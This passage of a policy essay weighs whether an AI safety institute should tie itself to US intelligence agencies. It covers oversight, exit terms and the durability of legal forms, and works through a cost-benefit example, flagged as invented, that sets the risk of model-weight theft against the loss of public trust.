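An overseer can examine information that is hidden from the public. The main American example was the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress made an independent agency with five members and access to classified files. In January 2014 it concluded that the bulk collection of phone records lacked a proper legal basis, more than a year before an appeals court reached a similar conclusion.

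In January 2025, Trump removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left one member, and the board needs three to open new inquiries or issue reports in its name. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling that July. The board had also lacked enough members for much of 2017 and 2018 because nobody had filled the seats. Anyone who wants to cite the board as a safeguard should first check that it has three members again.

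Inspectors general are another possibility. Most of what outsiders know about the 2015 Act comes from them, but they work inside the government, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, though not the one at DHS.

A safety body could instead choose its own overseers, perhaps a former judge and a lawyer from a civil-liberties group, with the right to read the agreement and the log and to say publicly whether the parties are keeping to the terms. They would be more persuasive to critics than an official would. The government could still end the oversight by withdrawing their security clearances, so the agreement should make such a withdrawal grounds for ending the relationship.

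### Conditions for ending the tie

An exit clause reassures employees because those who object to the alliance can argue for invoking the clause instead of resigning. The conditions for invoking it have to be events that anyone inside the organisation can recognise, such as a blocked report or an overseer losing clearance. People would disagree about whether a vaguer condition, such as "a loss of trust", had been met.

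An automatic end date puts the burden on those who want to continue the agreement. The 2015 Act's expiry date, however, was supposed to make Congress review the programme but has mostly given one senator a way to press for something else. A safety body can reduce the risk of this happening by letting its own board renew the agreement with a simple vote, and by arranging in advance for a private firm to provide warnings if the agency stops.

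A company that leaves also can't recover what the agency already has. The 2015 Act's limits continue to apply to information shared before it expires. A contract should have the same rule, and should require the agency to delete any copy of a model. Outsiders could not verify the deletion, so it is safer for the company to keep the weights and let the agency test the model on the company's servers.

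### Statute, contract and executive memorandum

How long a term lasts depends a good deal on where it is written down.

| Form, from hardest to easiest to undo | Who can undo it | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president together, or Congress by doing nothing if the law has an end date | The 2015 Act lapsed twice, and the oversight board lost its quorum |
| Contract | Both parties by agreement, and usually the government alone by ending the contract | The Pentagon and OpenAI can lift OpenAI's exclusion of intelligence agencies between themselves |
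| Executive memorandum | The president, by signing another | Trump replaced Biden's limits after 19 months |

The memorandum in the last row is National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which Biden signed in October 2024. A framework published with it banned certain uses of AI in national security, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights or removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. It classed other uses as high-impact and required extra testing and supervision for them. Zelikow and colleagues noted within weeks that the memorandum had the force of law "unless rescinded by the next president".

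Trump did so on 5 June 2026 with NSPM-11, the same memorandum that offers security partnerships to AI companies. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the memorandum requires AI use to comply with the Constitution and privacy law but has no comparable framework of banned and high-impact uses. EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although the law also protects other US residents.

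Some uses that the old framework banned were already illegal and stayed illegal after it disappeared. The greatest loss was its rules on testing and supervising uses that are lawful but risky. A company that had agreed to work with an agency in 2025 because of those rules would have lost them even though its contract had not changed. It could have avoided this by copying the rules into the contract.

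A safety body can support a statute, as Americans for Responsible Innovation has done with Section 702 reform, but it cannot pass one. For most bodies, a contract is the best available way to set terms with an agency. A memorandum of understanding is usually weaker because courts generally cannot enforce it. The most durable terms may be those the body can carry out alone. For example, a president cannot rescind its decision to keep user data out of its reports, although a court can still order it to hand the data over.

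### Signs that a tie is going wrong

Terms rarely disappear all at once, so somebody at the safety body should check them on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. The clearest sign of trouble is findings that stop appearing. One late report may only mean that engineers are still repairing a flaw, but if the agency cannot name the repair or give a publication date, the delay is probably permanent.

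It is harder to notice an agency's purposes widening, because each step looks reasonable. An agency that first asked about attacks on the company may next ask about attacks on its customers, and then about a customer who seems suspicious. Comparing the latest quarter's requests with the first quarter's would show the change better than judging each request alone. The purpose of meetings can widen in the same way, if officials who buy AI models start to attend sessions about protecting them. Another bad sign is that the agency starts contacting engineers directly, bypassing the civilian body meant to be the intermediary.

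Staff will have to keep some details secret, but any agreement with an agency should let them tell a colleague or a reporter that the tie exists, what it is for and who oversees it. Defense Daily reports that Trump has directed federal contractors to notify and work with the White House when Congress asks for information about their government work. A safety body with a federal contract should find out whether this applies to it, and tell its overseers if it does.

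The body can test for this problem by asking an employee who works with the agency to write a one-page public description of the arrangement. If the agency's lawyers take months to approve it, or approve only a sentence, the body can no longer explain the arrangement to the people whose trust it needs.

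## Comparing gain and cost: a worked example

An organisation that has negotiated the best terms it can get still has to decide whether to sign. Rough numbers help, even when they are mostly guesses, because the organisation can use them to see which guesses affect the decision.

### The rule

A tie to an intelligence agency is worth having if

fall in the yearly chance of theft × loss from a theft > sum, over the audiences, of (chance of losing the audience × what it is worth)

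The left side is the marginal gain and the right side is the legitimacy cost. To compare them, we can measure both in months of the organisation's work. Its director can ask herself how many months of work she would give up to prevent a theft, and how many to keep her foreign partners.

Writers on surveillance have used both parts of this rule, the gain and the cost. In *NSA Surveillance*, an opinion column against NSA spying on Americans, Hooper defines the benefit as the fall in the probability of an attack times the damage averted. The President's Review Group, which Barack Obama appointed after the Snowden disclosures, was more concerned with the cost. It asked in 2013 whether added safety was "worth the sacrifice in terms of individual privacy, personal liberty, and public trust". It also told officials to count the risks to foreign relations and trade.

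The group recommended ending the NSA's bulk collection of phone records largely because the agency could search the phone companies' own records instead, even if that was less efficient. It compared bulk collection with this alternative, not just with having no records at all. An AI safety body should likewise compare its options with each other, choose the one with the largest net gain, and refuse them all if none has a net gain.

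### An invented institute

Suppose a safety institute holds copies of frontier models' weights while it tests them. It counts a theft of the weights as a loss of 100 units, or about eight years of its work, and puts the chance of one at 10 per cent a year. A civilian channel for the intelligence agencies' warnings would cut the chance to 8 per cent, and a direct tie to the NSA would cut it to 7. These numbers and the costs of the direct tie in this table are invented.

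| Audience | Chance of losing it | What it is worth | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-liberties groups | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| AI ethics researchers | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Foreign governments | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Staff | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 2.1 |

The institute is most likely to lose the ethics researchers, the group it depends on least. Losing its staff would do the most harm but is unlikely. The legitimacy loss from the civilian channel is 0.7 units, a third of the loss from the direct tie.

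| Option | Yearly chance of theft | Security gain | Legitimacy cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tie | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Civilian channel | 8% | 2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Direct NSA tie | 7% | 3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

The civilian channel has a net gain of 1.3 units a year, compared with 0.9 for the direct tie. Moving from the channel to the direct tie adds one unit of security but loses another 1.4 units of legitimacy. A director who compared the direct tie only with doing nothing would agree to it, because 0.9 is more than zero, and would end up 0.4 units a year worse off than with the channel.

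The direct tie is the better choice once a theft does more than 140 units of harm, because the extra percentage point of protection is then worth more than 1.4 units. If a theft does less than 35 units of harm, even the civilian channel is not worth having.

### Which inputs decide the result

The next table changes one input at a time and shows where the direct tie draws level with the civilian channel.

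| Input | Value in the example | Value at which the two options are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | 100 | 140 |
| Chance of theft without a tie, if each option cuts it by the same proportion as before | 10% | 14% |
| Chance of theft with the direct tie | 7% | 6.6% |
| Chance of theft with the civilian channel | 8% | 8.4% |
| Total legitimacy cost of the direct tie, if the channel still costs a third of it | 2.1 | 1.5 |
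| The channel's cost as a share of the direct tie's | One third | Just over half |

The result is most sensitive to how much each option reduces the chance of theft. A change of 0.4 percentage points in either figure could reverse it. Whether the institute keeps the ethics researchers hardly affects the choice. The civilian channel would still be the better option even if the institute were certain to keep them.

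At a loss of 100 units, the direct tie has to prevent one more theft every 71 years than the channel does. The example assumes it prevents one more every 100 years. The institute will not learn from experience whether the direct tie reaches the required rate, because no director will hold the job long enough to notice the difference.

The chance of theft without a tie is also poorly known. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. If five companies had each faced a 10 per cent chance of theft a year for three years, the probability of no thefts would be about 21 per cent, so a clean record would not be very surprising. At 1 per cent a year, the probability would be 86 per cent. The public record therefore favours the lower figure, but only if the victims would have noticed a theft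 and announced it. With a 1 per cent chance of theft and the same proportional cuts, the channel would gain 0.2 units and the direct tie 0.3, so the institute should refuse both.

The loss from a theft depends on whose losses the institute counts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a stolen model could be stripped of its safeguards and misused, and that a rival state could wipe out years of technological lead and worsen the race between countries. If the institute counted only its own embarrassment and repairs, it might put a theft at 30 units and refuse both ties. An organisation that exists to prevent severe harm should count the harm to everyone, which could easily exceed 140 units. But then it also has to count the trust that other safety groups lose because of its tie, as Save the Children's expulsion from Pakistan shows.

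Uncertainty about the loss from a theft tends to favour the direct tie. Suppose the institute thinks the loss is equally likely to be 10, 100 or 1,000 units. At the average of 370, the direct tie is worth 9.0 units and the channel 6.7, although the channel is still worth more at the middle estimate. Before acting on this, the institute should average over the possible legitimacy costs in the same way, because a scandal could also be ten times worse than expected.

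The chances of losing each audience may be set too high for a tie limited to help with security, since the visible losses from such ties have been small so far. If every chance were half as large, the direct tie would be worth 1.95 units and the channel 1.65. The institute could improve these figures by asking its engineers and foreign partners which of the two arrangements they would accept. In a similar effort, RAND's *Security, At What Cost?* (Robinson, Potoglou and colleagues, 2010) tried to quantify how the general public trades liberty and privacy against security.

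### Checking the agency's own estimate

The institute would probably get its estimate of the direct tie's benefit from the agency offering the tie. Dempsey, who served on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board when it examined the bulk phone records, gives a reason for caution in *Data Collection* (2021). In June 2013 the NSA's director said the newly disclosed programmes had contributed to understanding, and often disrupting, terrorist plots in 54 cases. By December he credited the phone records with a part in eight cases. The board finished its review in 2014 and found one case in which the records had arguably identified an unknown suspect, who was sending small sums to a Somali militia and was not planning an attack.

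The director's first figure had combined the phone records with Section 702, which the board did find valuable. The lesson is therefore to ask what each arrangement achieved, without assuming that every claimed benefit will turn out to be negligible. Dempsey himself had expected the phone records to be effective, and he thinks critics are wrong to avoid asking whether a programme works.

When nobody has a good estimate, the institute can work backwards and ask how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. This method is called break-even analysis. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and former member of the President's Review Group, recommends it in *Beyond Cheneyism and Snowdenism* (2016) for national-security decisions whose costs and benefits are hard to specify.

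John Mueller and Mark Stewart applied the method to the phone-records programme, whose cost was secret. Threatpost reports that they found the programme worthwhile only if its full cost was below $33.3 million a year, even on generous assumptions about its effectiveness. In an extract from their paper reproduced in the legal blog post *Metadata* (2014), they concluded that the cost considerably outweighed any benefit. For the invented institute, a direct tie would break even only if it reduced the yearly chance of theft by at least 1.4 points more than the channel would. It probably would not do so if the NSA cannot describe a kind of warning that the channel would lose or delay.

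### What the sum leaves out

The sum treats each audience separately, but one scandal could drive away several at once. The expected cost stays the same if losing all four is only as bad as the four losses added together, but an institute with no allies, foreign partners or staff would probably have to close, which is worse. Suppose closure adds a further 20 units to the cost. If the four losses are independent, the chance of all of them in one year is about 0.24 per cent, which adds only 0.05 units to the expected cost. If they coincide as often as their separate probabilities allow, the chance rises to 10 per cent and the addition to 2 units. The direct tie is then worth −1.1 units, while the channel, with a third of the risk, is still worth about 0.6.

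The example also assumes that a lost audience returns after a year. Some Pakistani parents returned to vaccination fairly quickly, but the Congress for Cultural Freedom never regained its influence. If each audience stayed away for three years, the costs would triple to 6.3 and 2.1 units, and neither option would be worth having.

Because trust recovers slowly, an institute has reason to start with the lighter tie, the channel. It can sign with the NSA later, but if it signs with the NSA first, moving to the channel will not restore the trust it has lost. It may also find the NSA tie hard to leave. Dempsey notes that officials hesitate to end a surveillance programme because somebody may blame them for the next attack. The successor to the bulk phone records programme cost at least $100 million over its short life, and in a report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB),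 two members concluded of the programme as it had actually operated that "the game is not worth the candle". A director who ended the NSA's warnings a month before a theft would have trouble defending her decision, even if the warnings had been useless.

Staff departures also affect the left side of the rule, as in the earlier example of Anna's resignation. Suppose departures raise the chance of theft by three percentage points. That adds 0.3 units to the expected cost of the direct tie and 0.1 to the expected cost of the channel. The direct tie is then worth 0.6 units and the channel 1.2.

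Refusing also has a downside, which the example sets at zero. Without help from safety researchers, the NSA might miss a dangerous ability, or designate a harmless model and delay its use by defenders. If the institute's absence made the rules one unit worse, both ties would be one unit better relative to refusing. The choice between the two ties would change only if the influence gained through direct contact were worth over 0.4 units more than the influence gained through the channel. Working closely with an agency does not guarantee influence, so the institute should ask the agency which decisions its researchers would help to make. If the agency cannot name any, the institute would share the blame for the rules without having improved them.

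### Whether legitimacy can be traded at all

Some critics would reject this kind of calculation however carefully the institute did it. In a 2003 essay, reprinted in Dyzenhaus's *Civil Rights and Security*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron questioned the idea of balancing liberty against security. Many theories treat rights as limits on what a government may do for the general good. In Meisels's summary of Waldron's discussion (*How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*, 2005), such rights give way only in special circumstances, mainly to protect other people's rights. Those who want to restrict them have to show that security would improve substantially. Waldron also objected that talk of balance can hide the fact that a few people lose liberty to make the majority safer.

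The worked example has this fault. It values foreign governments at four units because the institute needs their testers. It gives no value to Marek, whose mail the NSA reads, because he can do nothing for the institute. The rule measures what the institute loses when people object, and the people with the most reason to object may have no way to cause it any loss.

If a public institute helps decide which models a company may release, its right to do so depends on the public's acceptance, and better security cannot make up for losing that acceptance. This objection is weaker against a nonprofit that only offers advice, because it claims no authority over releases.

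The main reply is that refusing to weigh legitimacy does not remove the conflict, because audiences want incompatible things. A British ministry may want GCHQ involved, and a Brazilian one may not. If every audience's trust were an absolute limit, each would have a veto and no arrangement would survive. Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, defends trade-offs in general by describing a frontier. A policy below the frontier can be changed to improve both security and liberty, but a policy on it can improve one only by reducing the other. He argues that critics have not produced a well-specified alternative. On his account, an agreement with needless secrecy is below the frontier, and the institute should remove that secrecy before it gives up any security.

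Legitimacy can also be part of security. The Intercept (2015) quotes Joel Brenner, a former senior lawyer at the NSA, on officials who did not want to ask Congress to authorise a secret surveillance programme. He told them that it could not stay secret forever and that its disclosure would "create a firestorm and divide the country". He regarded the public's broad support for the agency as a strategic asset. His view supports giving trust more weight in the comparison, but it does not show that trust outweighs every possible gain.

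The most defensible approach is to rule some arrangements out first and compare only those that remain. The President's Review Group did this, saying that officials should weigh most risks but never use surveillance to punish political enemies, suppress dissent or help favoured companies, whatever the benefit. Sunstein likewise combines break-even analysis with a ban on illicit grounds for surveillance. Dempsey wants more attention to effectiveness but says that effectiveness should not excuse illegal conduct such as torture. An AI safety institute could refuse any arrangement that secretly uses safety checks to collect information on users, or that requires the institute to lie about the relationship. Those arrangements would remain excluded even if a theft were valued at 10,000 units.

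People will still disagree about what to rule out. Someone who thinks all warrantless interception under Section 702 violates rights may reject the civilian channel along with the direct tie, because both pass on warnings from that interception. Someone who objects only to the searches for Americans' messages could accept either. Meisels leans towards security, since she regards personal safety as a precondition of liberty. The institute's directors have to settle this before they fill in any numbers, and some may reasonably vote against a tie even if the calculation comes out in its favour.
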